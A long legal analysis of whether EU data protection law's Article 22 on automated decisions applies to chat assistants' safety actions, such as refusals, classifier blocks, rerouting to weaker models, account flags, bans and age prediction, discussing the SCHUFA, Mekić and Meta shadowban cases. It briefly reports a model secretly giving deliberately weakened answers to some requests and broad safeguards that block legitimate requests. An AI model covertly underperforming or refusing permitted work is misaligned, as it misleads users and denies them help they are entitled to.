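# Automated decision rights and safety actions in chat assistants under data protection law

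## What chat assistants do automatically, and what Article 22 says

Automated decision rights are the rights people have when a machine makes a decision that matters to them and no person is meaningfully involved. In the European Union, the main one is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal information since May 2018. The article's drafters had online credit applications and automated recruitment in mind. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude now treat their users in a similarly automatic way by declining requests, passing them to weaker models, watching some accounts more closely than others, and closing accounts. Anthropic banned about 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025).

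It is unsettled whether Article 22 covers the safety actions that chat assistants take automatically. No court or regulator appears to have applied it to a chat assistant's attempts to prevent harm, and the nearest rulings concern social media, ride-hailing and credit scoring. Applying those rulings to chat assistants requires some knowledge of what the assistants do and what the Article requires.

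An assistant's provider is the company that runs it. A safety action is anything the provider does to a request or an account to prevent harm. The safety layer is the models, rules and staff used to choose and carry out these actions. A false positive is a safety action against someone who did nothing the rule was meant to catch.

### From a message to a reply

When a user asks how a particular virus enters human cells, the first safeguard is the assistant's own training. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI describes training its models to refuse requests for instructions or planning that could enable violence, while still answering neutral questions about violence, leaving out operational detail where necessary. The same model that would have written the answer writes the refusal, and the user's account does not change. The user can usually see what happened, but an answer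 that omits detail may look complete.

Providers also use classifiers, which are models that score a message, a conversation or an account for a type of harm or rule violation. Anthropic uses Claude models that it has prompted or fine-tuned for the task. It can run several at once, each to detect one kind of harm, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Anthropic also compares uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material. OpenAI scans prompts, replies and uploads, and the typical result is a warning or a blocked reply, according to *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*.

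Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Fable models, and they check everything the model reads, including files, stored memory and web search results (*Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*). A request to summarize a web page can therefore trigger a block because of the page's contents rather than anything the user wrote.

Anthropic distinguishes classifier blocks from the model's own refusals in its developer documentation. Both reach the developer's software as a refusal, but a block includes a code for the classifier involved. Either can fairly be called a "refusal" as long as the account is unaffected.

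The virus question might instead be rerouted to a different model, usually a weaker or more restricted one. Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that when a biology classifier fires on Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 5, which can give a malicious user less help. Anthropic calls these safeguards intentionally broad and advises professional biologists against relying on Fable models for now. A user can turn automatic switching off, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation. Rerouting can also add a small cost, because Anthropic bills some requests that its classifiers block before any output appears and charges separately for the substitute's answer.

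Anthropic now shows users when it reroutes them, but one of its safeguards was initially hidden. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 was deliberately giving weakened answers to some requests about building advanced language models without telling users. Anthropic said this affected roughly 0.03% of traffic. Fortune reported that, after researchers complained, Anthropic decided to have flagged requests visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

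OpenAI's best-documented rerouting of users between models concerned emotional conversations. Willison (2025) reproduces a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, that the system might switch models for individual messages when a conversation touched on sensitive topics, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The Decoder pointed out that ChatGPT did not tell users otherwise. OpenAI retired GPT-4o and the original GPT-5, the models involved, from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the episode is better evidence of what a provider can do than of what ChatGPT does today.

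### From a message to the account

If a user keeps sending messages that trigger classifiers, the provider may act on the account. The mildest step is a warning. An OpenAI warning does not restrict anything by itself, but further violations can lead to account closure. Anthropic also warns users. For businesses that connect their own software to its models through an application programming interface (API), the warnings depend on violations across the whole API account.

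A less visible step is the account flag, a stored mark or score that can affect how the provider treats the account later. *Our Approach to User Safety* says Anthropic may apply "enhanced safety filters" to people who repeatedly break its rules, which makes its detection models more sensitive for those people. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions "account trust signals" among the things Anthropic is factoring in to block fewer legitimate requests. If such signals work as the phrase suggests, the same question could be answered for one account and blocked for another.

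Throttling limits how much or how fast an account can use the service. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* recommends it to business customers for dealing with repeat violators. OpenAI has a related measure that limits which models an account can use. Its *Troubleshooting model feature access* lists possible violations of its terms and suspicious logins among the causes, along with innocent ones such as a model at full capacity. The effect can resemble rerouting, except that the account's history triggers it, not the message. In the forum thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, about events in August 2026, paying users complained that a much smaller model was answering them while the interface still showed the one they had chosen. OpenAI replied that account activity could temporarily limit access even on a paid plan, and that it could not give details of the checks.

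Providers also suspend and ban users, and some suspensions cover a single model. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may withdraw a developer's access to its models with the strongest hacking abilities if traffic that looks like hacking passes a certain threshold. If the developer labels each end user with an identifier, OpenAI can cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without those identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access because of what one customer typed.

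A ban closes the account. OpenAI says trained staff assess flagged activity before it bans anyone, and it may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. People banned by Anthropic can still log in to appeal, delete the account or export their data, although the violation may restrict what they can export.

Age prediction can change a user's service without any accusation of wrongdoing. OpenAI began rolling it out in January 2026, with the EU to follow within weeks (Panzer, 2026, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*). The system uses signals such as the general topics a person discusses, when they use ChatGPT and the age of the account. If it predicts that a user is under 18, the account moves to a version with less sensitive content and fewer features, even if the user gave an adult's date of birth at registration. An adult can reverse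 this by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company. OpenAI explains this process in *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. The rule is stricter in Italy, where OpenAI gives users 60 days to finish verification and then disables the account until they do.

Last, the provider may tell someone else. OpenAI reports attempts to upload child sexual abuse material, according to *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025). It may also alert parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if its systems and reviewers see possible signs of serious self-harm. After a closer investigation, it notifies the police when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk to others.

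The actions differ a good deal in how far they reach, how long they last and whether the user hears of them.

| Safety action | Reach | Duration | Notice to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the model | One reply | That reply | The reply itself, though missing detail can pass unseen |
| Outright block at Anthropic | One request | Until the user changes the request | The request visibly fails |
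| Rerouting at Anthropic | One conversation | The rest of it, unless the user switches back | A notice, and a label naming the model |
| Rerouting of emotional messages at OpenAI in 2025 | One message | That message | Only on asking |
| Account-based model limits at OpenAI | The account | Until an automatic reassessment | Possible, with few details |
| Warning at OpenAI | The account | No stated end | A notification, with an appeal link |
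| Enhanced filters at Anthropic | The account | Until a period with few or no violations | None mentioned |
| Suspension at OpenAI | The account | A limited period; seven days for the API's cybersecurity checks | A notification for accounts, an error code on the API |
| Ban at OpenAI | The account, possibly the person's others | Permanent, unless an appeal succeeds | Normally an email with the reason |
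| Age estimate at OpenAI | The account | Until verification or a new estimate | An email and a prompt, if an adult account moves |
| Report to police by OpenAI | The person | Beyond the provider's control | None mentioned |

Nearly all of this comes from the providers' own descriptions, which leave gaps. For example, in *Transparency & content moderation*, OpenAI says only that it "may notify" a user of its reasons for enforcement.

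### Whose data, and who answers for it

The GDPR applies to the processing of personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. A chat history tied to an account is personal data, and so is a classifier's score once the provider stores it with the account. The data subject is the person the data relates to, and the controller is whoever decides why and how to use the data. The provider is the controller for ChatGPT and the Claude apps. When another business builds a service on a provider's model, the two may divide the responsibilities.

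Profiling is automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, interests, reliability or behaviour. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, quotes the full definition in its draft guidance *What is ADM?*, revised in March 2026. ChatGPT's age prediction fits the definition easily. A classifier that checks one message for bomb-making instructions fits it less well, because it evaluates the message rather than its writer. It comes closer to profiling as scores from many messages accumulate on one account.

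### The four paragraphs of Article 22

Under Article 22(1), a person has the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated ...", including profiling, if the decision has legal effects for that person or "similarly significantly affects" them. Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* connects this rule with human dignity through the idea that nobody should become the mere object of a machine's decision.

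Paragraph 2 allows such decisions in three cases, which GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists. The decision may be necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. EU or national law may authorise it, provided that the law also protects the person's rights and interests. Or the person may have given explicit consent. The contract exception is the most natural one for a provider to rely on, but it is debatable whether an automated ban is "necessary" for its contract with the user.

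Paragraph 3 requires safeguards in the contract and consent cases. The controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards.

Paragraph 4 restricts the use of sensitive data, which the GDPR calls special categories: health, sex life and sexual orientation, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, ethnic origin, trade union membership, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. Even when one of the three exceptions applies, a controller may base an automated decision on such data only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest. Both require suitable safeguards. A chat assistant cannot avoid such data as a lender often can, because people tell it about their illnesses and politics. A safety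 layer that responds to signs of suicidal distress is probably using health data.

### A prohibition, or a right the user must invoke?

Paragraph 1 uses the word "right", and for years lawyers disagreed about its effect. Some thought a controller may take automated decisions until somebody objects. Others thought a controller may not take them unless one of the three exceptions applies, even if nobody objects.

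Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, names the legal scholars Tosoni and Thouvenin and colleagues among those who took the first view. The Article's wording supports this view, as does its place in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, close to the right to object. But the safeguards in paragraph 3 apply to people who have consented or signed a contract. If every other automated decision were lawful until challenged, someone who had agreed to nothing would, oddly, start with less protection than someone who had agreed.

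Most scholars took the second view, as did the Article 29 Working Party, through which Europe's data protection authorities then coordinated their positions. In its guidelines, the Working Party interpreted paragraph 1 as a general prohibition that applies even if the person does nothing. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed those guidelines. In *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, Ireland's Data Protection Commission similarly tells the public that automated processing of this kind is permitted only in the three cases. The Irish regulator's position matters here because Anthropic provides Claude.ai in the EU through an Irish company.

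The Court of Justice of the European Union sided with the regulators in December 2023. The case concerned whether producing a credit score, as Germany's major credit bureau SCHUFA does, could itself be an automated decision under Article 22. In its reasoning, the CJEU (2023) described paragraph 1 as a prohibition in principle, which a person does not have to invoke. Mike treats the dispute as resolved, and a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), published a week after the judgment, already described a "general prohibition" with exceptions. The German court had not asked about this point, but a provider that relied on the older, looser reading would now be contradicting both the court and the regulators.

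Whether Article 22 is read as a right that users must invoke or as a prohibition has large practical consequences for chat assistants. A right that users must invoke is of little use to someone who does not know that a smaller model is answering, or that a flag has made the filters stricter. Mike argues more generally that a duty to object would most burden the people least able to meet it. Under the prohibition, the provider needs a lawful exception before it takes the first decision of this kind, whether or not users object.

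### The conditions that must all be met

The prohibition in Article 22 applies only if the three conditions in paragraph 1 are met, as set out in the SCHUFA judgment. There must be a decision about a person, it must rest solely on automated processing, meaning that no human was meaningfully involved, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. If any condition is missing, Article 22 does not apply, though the rest of the GDPR still does. In 2021, the Spanish regulator found that Caixabank's staff used their own judgment when they set credit terms, so Article 22 did not apply, but it still fined the bank €6 million for failures of transparency and consent.

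Whether Article 22 applies does not depend on how sophisticated the technology is. In 2019 the Finnish regulator applied it to a lender, Svea Ekonomi, that automatically rejected applicants based on an age threshold. A blocklist or an image match can therefore qualify as readily as a large language model. The processing does not have to involve profiling either.

The ICO advises organisations to consider the three conditions together, because a mistake about one leads to mistakes about the others. Suppose that a classifier flags an account, the flag tightens the filters for a month, and a member of staff then reviews the case and decides against a ban. An organisation that counts only the decision about the ban will conclude that a person was involved, but nobody was involved in tightening the filters, which may itself have been a decision.

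## Is a refusal, a score or a flag a "decision" about a person?

The GDPR does not define "decision". Much of a safety layer's work consists of producing scores and flags that the user never sees, before any final step that would be called a decision in everyday speech, such as closing an account. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether an earlier step can count as a decision in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the first time the Court had interpreted Article 22.

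### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA tells businesses how likely a consumer is to meet payment commitments. To produce a score, it assigns the consumer to a group with similar characteristics and predicts that the consumer will behave as the group has.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, anonymised as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but not the factors it used or their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It added that it only sent information to its business partners, and that the partners made the decisions about contracts.

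The data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020, and OQ took the matter to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether SCHUFA already makes an Article 22 decision by automatically producing a score, when it sends the score to another company that "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

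The Court answered yes. It reasoned that a "decision" need not be a formal legal act, because Article 22(1) covers acts that significantly affect a person as well as acts with legal effects. It also cited recital 71, a passage in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, under which a decision "may include a measure" and which gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court therefore found the concept broad enough to include calculating someone's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling. To assess the effect on OQ, the Court relied on the German court's finding that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score is too low.

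Under the Court's holding, producing a score is itself a decision if the score plays a "determining role" in what the recipient does. The same score could therefore be a decision if one bank follows it blindly, but only information if another weighs it among many factors. Helbing notes that the Court never defined "determining", which has drawn criticism.

The Court also saw a risk that, with three parties involved, a narrow reading of "decision" would leave a gap in protection and let companies circumvent Article 22. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have escaped the article's conditions even though its score had practically settled the matter. OQ would also have struggled to learn the reason for the refusal. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but only from the company that makes it. SCHUFA could have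 replied that it had made no decision, and the bank could not have explained the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

### The argument that a refusal is a decision

SCHUFA's score was a judgement about a person, which the company stored and sent to others. A chat assistant's refusal is a reply to a message. The argument that it is nonetheless a decision about the user has four premises:

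1. The prompt is the user's personal data.
2. The refusal results from automated processing of the prompt.
3. The refusal settles an outcome for that user, who asked for an answer and does not get one.
4. If automated processing of someone's personal data settles an outcome for that person, the result is a decision about that person.

It is hard to dispute that a logged-in user's prompt is personal data. A record that an account holder asked how a virus enters human cells is information about that person, even though the question itself contains no facts about them. The argument is weaker when someone uses an assistant without an account and the provider has no realistic means of identifying them.

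The refusal also clearly results from automated processing, whether the model declines or a separate classifier blocks the reply. It settles an outcome, which is what lawyers usually mean by a decision. Helbing describes a decision as a choice between at least two alternatives that has an effect in the outside world. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), from the UK regulator, the ICO, defines it even more loosely, as a conclusion or outcome, reached after analysis, that may influence actions or engage someone's rights. The ICO even counts a video service's choice of what to recommend, though it considers the effect too slight in most cases for the special rules to apply.

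EU regulators have taken a similarly broad view. In September 2025 the European Data Protection Board published draft guidelines on how the GDPR fits with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Stieffatre reports in *European Data Protection Board publishes guidelines* that the Board considers that recommender systems may involve an Article 22 decision. The draft also treats automated content removal and account suspension as possible Article 22 decisions, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Services Act and the GDPR*. The Board adopted the final version on 17 September 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on Guidelines 3/2025*.

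Content removal is the closest of these to a refusal, since the platform acts on one item and leaves the account alone. The comparison is imperfect because removal takes down the user's own speech to other people, while a refusal only withholds an answer.

The fourth premise causes most of the difficulty because it treats any outcome *for* a person as a decision *about* that person, and the two may be different.

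### Does a refusal judge the request or the person?

One objection is that a refusal which depends only on the words typed would meet anyone who typed them. The ICO has an example that seems to help a provider here. A business decides in advance which payment cards it accepts, and its system then accepts or rejects cards accordingly. In the ICO's view the system decides nothing, because a person has already set the rule. (Whether designing a system counts as human involvement in its decisions is a separate question, and the ICO's answer is no.)

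A blocklist of forbidden phrases resembles the card example, but a classifier does not resemble it much, because nobody at the provider decided beforehand that a particular sentence about viruses would score 0.83 and fail. The system calculated the score from the sentence, and the result might surprise the provider's staff.

A decision can be about a person even if anyone else with the same input would get the same result. SCHUFA would presumably give the same score to any two people with identical records, and its score was still a decision about OQ. But a credit record describes a person, while a prompt mostly describes what someone wants. So the objection has to be that a refusal evaluates a request and not the person who made it.

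The view that a decision must involve some evaluation of the person has more legal support. Recital 71 concerns decisions "evaluating personal aspects" of someone, and the Court relied on it in SCHUFA. Helbing infers that a decision requires at least a minimum of such evaluation, so on his view a door lock that only compares fingerprints makes no decision about the person at the door. The ICO also requires some evaluation or analysis of personal information. *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR* (Davis and Schwemer, 2023) quotes the legal scholar Lee Bygrave, who describes deciding about someone as adopting an "attitude, opinion or stance towards that person".

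Article 22(1) arguably covers some decisions that do not evaluate personal aspects. Its text does not require such an evaluation, and recitals help courts interpret a law but do not bind anyone by themselves. The article covers automated processing "including profiling". Since profiling already means evaluating personal aspects, the phrase suggests that some decisions without profiling are covered too. Davis and Schwemer accept that this is possible in principle. Any minimum level of evaluation also cannot be very demanding, since the Finnish regulator applied Article 22 to a lender's simple age limit, although age is at least a fact about the applicant.

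The Court did not have to choose between these readings, because SCHUFA's scoring obviously evaluated people. Requiring some evaluation of the person is probably the better reading. Otherwise, every automated response to a logged-in user, even a rejected password, would be a decision about that user. The broader reading is not absurd, because the requirement of a serious effect would exclude most of these trivial cases, but the word "decision" would itself exclude almost nothing.

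Helbing raises a further objection based on the words "subject to". A person is subject to a decision if someone else sets the rules and the person has no substantial influence over them. People who steer a result through their own input, as with a search engine, are not subject to it. A refused user can often rephrase the question and get an answer, which makes the assistant resemble a search engine. But the user cannot see or change the threshold, and the provider may see rewording a blocked request as an attempt to evade its rules. The objection is strongest for refusals caused by clumsy wording and much weaker for users whose whole subject is off limits.

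### Four cases

A refusal based only on the text of a new conversation is probably not a decision about a person. For example, if a user asks for help growing a dangerous pathogen and a classifier blocks the reply, the user is affected by an automated outcome, but the classifier has evaluated only the text, not the user. The case for calling the block a decision about the user is even weaker when the text that triggered it came from a web page the assistant had opened, because the classifier was then evaluating someone else's writing.

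Some refusals made without memory still evaluate the writer. If someone asks how many tablets would be fatal, a classifier for suicide risk estimates the writer's state of mind. A classifier for intent to hurt somebody does the same. These are conclusions about health or likely behaviour, both of which the GDPR lists in its definition of profiling. A single sentence can therefore be enough for a decision about a person, depending on what the classifier is built to detect. Article 22 applies only if the refusal also affects the user seriously enough.

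The second case is a refusal that draws on earlier conversations. Imagine that a user spends several evenings telling an assistant how angry he is with his former wife. A week later he asks how to find out where someone lives from a photograph of their street. The assistant refuses because of the earlier conversations. It would have helped a different user with the same question, so the objection that anyone would have been refused does not apply. The refusal is a decision about him because the system used information about him to predict what he might do, much as in the ICO's example of a lettings platform that judges would-be customers by their payment history and past ratings.

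An assistant can also use memory to understand a request rather than to judge the user. The question "and how much of it would I need?" makes sense only in light of earlier messages. If "it" turns out to be an explosive, those messages clarify the request without revealing much about the user. A useful test is whether the assistant would have answered someone else who made the same request with the same meaning. If so, the refusal rests on a judgement about the user.

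The third case is an account flag that lowers the thresholds for later messages, as with Anthropic's enhanced filters for repeat violators. This clearly involves evaluating a person, but it is less clear whether the decision is storing the flag, tightening the filters, or blocking a later message.

UK guidance suggests that the decision happens when the provider acts on the flag. In one of the ICO's examples, an insurer analyses drivers' social media posts and gives each driver a risk score. The score is profiling, and using it to set the premium is the automated decision. The ICO's *Does article 22 apply to our use of profiling tools?* has an example closer to a safety layer. A social media service scores how likely each account is to be a bot. If the score is above a set level, the system decides that the account is a bot and disables it.

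By that reasoning, a flag that no system reads is profiling but not yet a decision. Once the flag tightens the filters, the provider has made a decision, because it has acted on its view of the user. The user may still be able to object to an unread flag, since Helbing points out that the GDPR's separate right to object covers profiling that merely prepares a decision.

SCHUFA would allow a court to go further and treat the flag itself as the decision, if the flag plays a determining role in later refusals. How often it does so depends on the user's messages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a classifier scores messages from 0 to 1, and that the provider blocks messages from ordinary accounts at 0.8 and from flagged accounts at 0.5. The flag then changes the outcome only for messages scoring between 0.5 and 0.8. If most of the user's messages are harmless, the flag will rarely change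 anything, whereas a low SCHUFA score led to a refusal in almost all cases. If she works in a sensitive field and many of her messages fall in that range, the flag may determine whether the assistant is any use to her.

Treating the tightening of the filters as the decision avoids this problem, because the tightening happens once and applies to everything the user writes afterwards. There is also less reason than in SCHUFA to treat the score itself as the decision, because the same provider holds the flag and applies the filters. The user can therefore get the relevant information from one company.

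Mike distinguishes between someone whom an algorithm passes over once and someone whom it flags, downranks or sanctions. The first has lost one opportunity, but the second has a different standing in the system from then on, which governs their future access. Mike uses this distinction to decide which effects are significant. It also helps to explain why a flag is more clearly about a person than a refusal is, because a flag stays with the user after the request is over and a refusal does not.

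### When a separate company acts on the provider's signal

The fourth case involves two companies. Suppose a business runs a language-tutoring app on a provider's model. The provider monitors the traffic, concludes that one of the app's users is probably trying to write malware, and sends the business a risk signal with that user's identifier. The app automatically closes the user's account.

The business took a decision when it closed the account. The provider probably took one too, because the business drew strongly on its signal, as the bank did on SCHUFA's score. The provider could not avoid this by arguing that it only supplies information, since SCHUFA made the same argument and lost. Both companies can have taken decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union was prepared to assume that the bank's refusal might also fall under Article 22, and it still held that the score did.

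The Court's worry about a gap applies at least as strongly here. The app's operator may know the user's name but not the basis for the signal, while the provider knows the basis but may know the user only as a string of characters. If Article 22 did not apply to the provider, the user could be left seeking an explanation from the operator, which cannot give one.

This answer could change if the business had staff who investigated the signal and often disagreed with it. The signal would then be one piece of evidence, and only the business would be deciding. According to Helbing, credit agencies try to secure this position by contract, obliging customers not to rely on a score alone or to a determining degree. A model provider could put the same clause in its terms, but depending on it would be unwise because the Court looked at how banks treated low scores in practice.

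The signal might also concern a message rather than a user. If the provider reports only that it blocked a certain request for a cybersecurity reason, it has evaluated only that request. If the business responds by expelling the customer, the business turns this into a judgement about a person, and the decision is its own.

Finally, the provider may be acting only on the business's behalf, which would make it a processor under the GDPR. SCHUFA was a controller, as the question put to the Court assumed. If the business asked for the risk signals and chose what they measure, the decision is the business's, even though the provider's computers did the scoring. If the provider produces the signals to enforce its own usage rules across all its customers, it looks much more like SCHUFA. The SCHUFA analogy is weakest on this point because the division of roles between model providers and app operators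 varies by contract.

### Chains of classifiers

Most safety layers have more than one classifier or possible outcome. In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale (2021) examined how Article 22 applies to processes with several stages, some automated and some manual. They identified five complications and doubted that courts or regulators could resolve them clearly, fairly and consistently in many realistic settings. In a Jotwell review of the article, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt considered the last complication, the law's focus on the final decision in a chain, perhaps the most significant.

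A chat assistant might use a small classifier to read every message and pass anything suspicious to a larger one. The larger classifier blocks some of these messages, and each block adds to a score on the account. At a certain score, the filters become stricter. At a higher score, a member of staff decides whether to ban the account, except that the system immediately suspends accounts with the highest scores.

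The first complication is that human review may be adequate for most users but absent for others. Staff may carefully examine nine cases in ten, while the system suspends the remaining users immediately, without any review. A provider that describes its process as "human-reviewed" because staff examine most cases would be wrong about those users.

Binns and Veale's second complication is that it can be unclear which step in a process is the decision. In the chain, it might be the larger classifier's block, the tightening of the filters or the ban. A related question is whether a step's seriousness depends on what it could lead to or on what it did lead to. An account score could lead to a ban, but most scores never will.

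The fourth complication is that early automated steps can rule out outcomes before a person is involved. A reviewer who sees only the messages the classifiers selected may never learn that the user is a toxicologist who asked four hundred ordinary questions in between. The reviewer can reject the ban, but still has to judge the user from that selection. The fifth is that lawyers who concentrate on the final step, here the ban, may overlook the earlier ones altogether.

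SCHUFA, decided two years after the article, settled part of this. A court can no longer assume that the decision is the last step in the process. Davis and Schwemer had argued for that result shortly before the judgment, saying it would be absurd if a company could avoid Article 22 by placing a person somewhere in the process, however little that person contributed. They also set out the main argument against their view. Article 22 is limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and if every automated recommendation is itself a decision, the human who acts on it no longer makes a difference and "solely" becomes redundant. The Court's requirement that the recommendation play a determining role partly answers this objection, because a recommendation that people regularly reject does not determine the outcome.

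The requirement also keeps the number of decisions in a chain manageable. A small classifier that passes a message to a larger one for a second check has determined nothing, because the larger one may clear it. If the larger classifier blocks the message, the two can be treated as one automated process with one result. Davis and Schwemer give a comparable example from banking, where the refusal of a transaction may be distinct from the money-laundering checks that preceded it. They also observe that a broader definition gives companies more decisions to explain.

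If every step is automated and run by the same provider, it matters little which classifier "decided". This becomes important when the chain passes to a person or another company, because someone can then claim that the real decision was taken elsewhere. In the imagined chain, the question is whether the account score determines what the reviewer does.

A provider also gains little by splitting the process into smaller steps. Mike argues that a series of automated steps can together amount to an Article 22 decision even if each is unremarkable by itself, and that courts and regulators may disregard a structure that a company designed to avoid a single decisive step. A user who meets slightly stricter filters, then a lower usage limit, and then a weaker model could rely on that argument if the steps come from a continuing assessment of the user and not from unrelated requests.

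## When an effect is serious enough

Article 22 covers a fully automated decision about a user only if its effects are legal or "similarly significant". The GDPR defines neither term, and its examples, online credit and recruitment, are quite different from a blocked question about viruses.

### The test

The Article 29 Working Party's guidelines contain a fuller test. A legal effect is a change to someone's rights or legal status, such as the denial of a social benefit, the refusal of entry to a country or the cancellation of a contract. Other effects are similarly significant if they are great or important enough to deserve attention. The decision must have the potential to do at least one of the following:

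- significantly affect the person's circumstances, behaviour or choices;
- have a prolonged or permanent impact on the person;
- at the extreme, lead to exclusion or discrimination.

The guidelines say that decisions about credit, health services, jobs and university admissions could reach this level. The word "similarly" was new in the GDPR, and the Working Party inferred from it that the effect must be comparable in weight to a legal one. This requirement also limits the second item on the list, because a trivial setting does not deserve attention just because it is permanent.

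The word "potential" matters to a provider because Article 22 is a prohibition. The provider has to know whether it applies before acting, when the effects have not yet happened.

The same action can also affect some people more seriously than others. The Working Party thought that an advert for a fashion shop would rarely affect anyone significantly, but that repeated adverts for expensive loans might if they target someone in financial difficulty. The ICO similarly tells online services to consider the nature of the service, the user and how that person uses it. A ban may not be significant for one user, but may be for another who loses money or suffers discrimination as a result. Messages that nudge users to reconsider their behaviour generally have less serious effects than bans or reports to the police.

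The ICO's view of bans is hard to reconcile with the Working Party's example of a cancelled contract. A user who opens an account accepts the provider's terms, and a permanent ban ends that agreement. If cancelling a contract is always a legal effect, every permanent ban meets the condition, even a ban on a forgotten free account. The argument for a legal effect is strongest when the user has paid for a period of access and loses the rest of it. The ICO's approach avoids treating every permanent ban as a legal effect, but it is guidance on UK law, so a provider with EU users would be unwise to assume that banning them has no legal effect because their accounts were free.

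### Mekić v Twitter

On 11 October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch Twitter user, posted a link to a news article about criticism of European plans to combat child sexual abuse material. The post quoted an objection that the authorities would scan the chats of hundreds of millions of people to find a relatively small number of criminals. It also included the article's headline, which contained the Dutch word for child pornography. Twitter's automatic keyword detector flagged the post as a possible breach of the company's child-abuse policy. Mekić's account and posts then stopped appearing in searches.

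Twitter did not tell Mekić about the restriction. He found out when other users said they could not find him, and on 13 October he asked Twitter for the personal data connected with it. Three days later Twitter reviewed the post, concluded that the restriction was unjustified and lifted it, again without telling him. In November it replied to his request by referring him to parts of its privacy policy. He learned which post had led to the restriction only in January 2024, after he had gone to court. In an email Twitter said it had safeguards meant to avoid such restrictions on journalists and researchers. It later pointed out in court that Mekić was a journalist writing a doctorate on automated decision-making.

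On 4 July 2024, the Amsterdam district court found that the restriction on Mekić's Twitter account was significant (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024). It had to decide this because the right to an explanation of an automated decision depends on the same threshold as Article 22. The restriction made Mekić harder to find and reduced his reach, which affected his work because he used the account to promote himself professionally. The court also found the possible consequences serious, because Twitter might have reported him to NCMEC, a US organisation that combats child abuse and can refer people to the authorities there, and the United States might then have refused him entry.

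Neither reason required proof that the harm had happened. The court mentioned no lost client or assignment. Twitter denied reporting Mekić, and the court rejected his request for data shared with NCMEC because he had not shown that any report existed. The court still counted the possibility of a report towards significance. Binns and Veale ask whether possible or actual consequences count, and the Amsterdam court effectively chose possible ones.

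This is consistent with the word "potential" in the guidelines, but it needs a limit, because almost any account flag could lead to something terrible through a long enough chain of events. In Mekić's case, the restriction came from a system for detecting child abuse, and such detection is known to lead to reports to NCMEC. A user could not plausibly make the same argument about an assistant's refusal to write a crude poem.

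The court accepted that Twitter was responsible for protecting its platform and could limit the account while it investigated. But Twitter had failed to inform Mekić, so the court gave it a month to provide the missing information or pay €4,000 for each day of delay. The later appeal concerned trade secrets in the moderation records, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026).

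### Meta's shadowban of a politician

A month before the Amsterdam ruling, a Belgian court of appeal considered a longer restriction (Hof van beroep Gent, 2024). *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, identifies the user as Tom Vandendriessche, a right-wing politician. Meta had removed several of his Facebook posts, including images of blackface and of a Nazi book burning, and had put a warning on his page. In February 2021 it also imposed a shadowban, which reduced how many people saw his unpaid posts and, according to Meta, lasted until the end of the year.

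The court held that removing the politician's posts and adding warnings had no legal effect on him and did not affect him significantly. It found that the shadowban did affect him significantly, because it greatly reduced his reach and Facebook is a very important way for politicians to spread a message. His posts reached an average of about 54,400 people in January 2021 and about 2,700 in March.

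The judgment does not explain further why the removals fell short. BDK Advokati infers that a handful of posts was too few. The court may also have considered losing individual posts less serious than losing most of an audience. Stolle (2024), in *Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning a politician by META*, connects the finding to the man's position as a politician, which suggests that the same fall in reach might not be serious enough for someone who posts holiday photographs.

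Meta had also blocked him from posting for a month, which is the sanction closest to suspending a user from a chat assistant. The court did not assess how significant the block was because he sought no remedy for it.

After finding the shadowban significant, the court accepted that automated enforcement was necessary for Meta's contract with him. The shadowban was still unlawful, partly because he had no way to contest it. The court awarded him €26,779 for advertisements he had bought to reach his own followers, and €500 for harm to his reputation from the warning and a separate notice on an advertisement. A sanction can therefore cause harm that deserves compensation without being significant enough for Article 22.

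Both rulings involved people who lost an audience. A chat assistant's user more often loses an answer or a tool, so the comparison is weaker. It is closest for people who earn their living with the assistant, because Mekić's use of his account was also related to his work.

### Can users simply switch to a rival?

A provider could object that its users have other options, since several companies offer capable assistants and opening a new account takes minutes. On this argument, banning a user is like turning away a shop customer who can buy the same thing next door.

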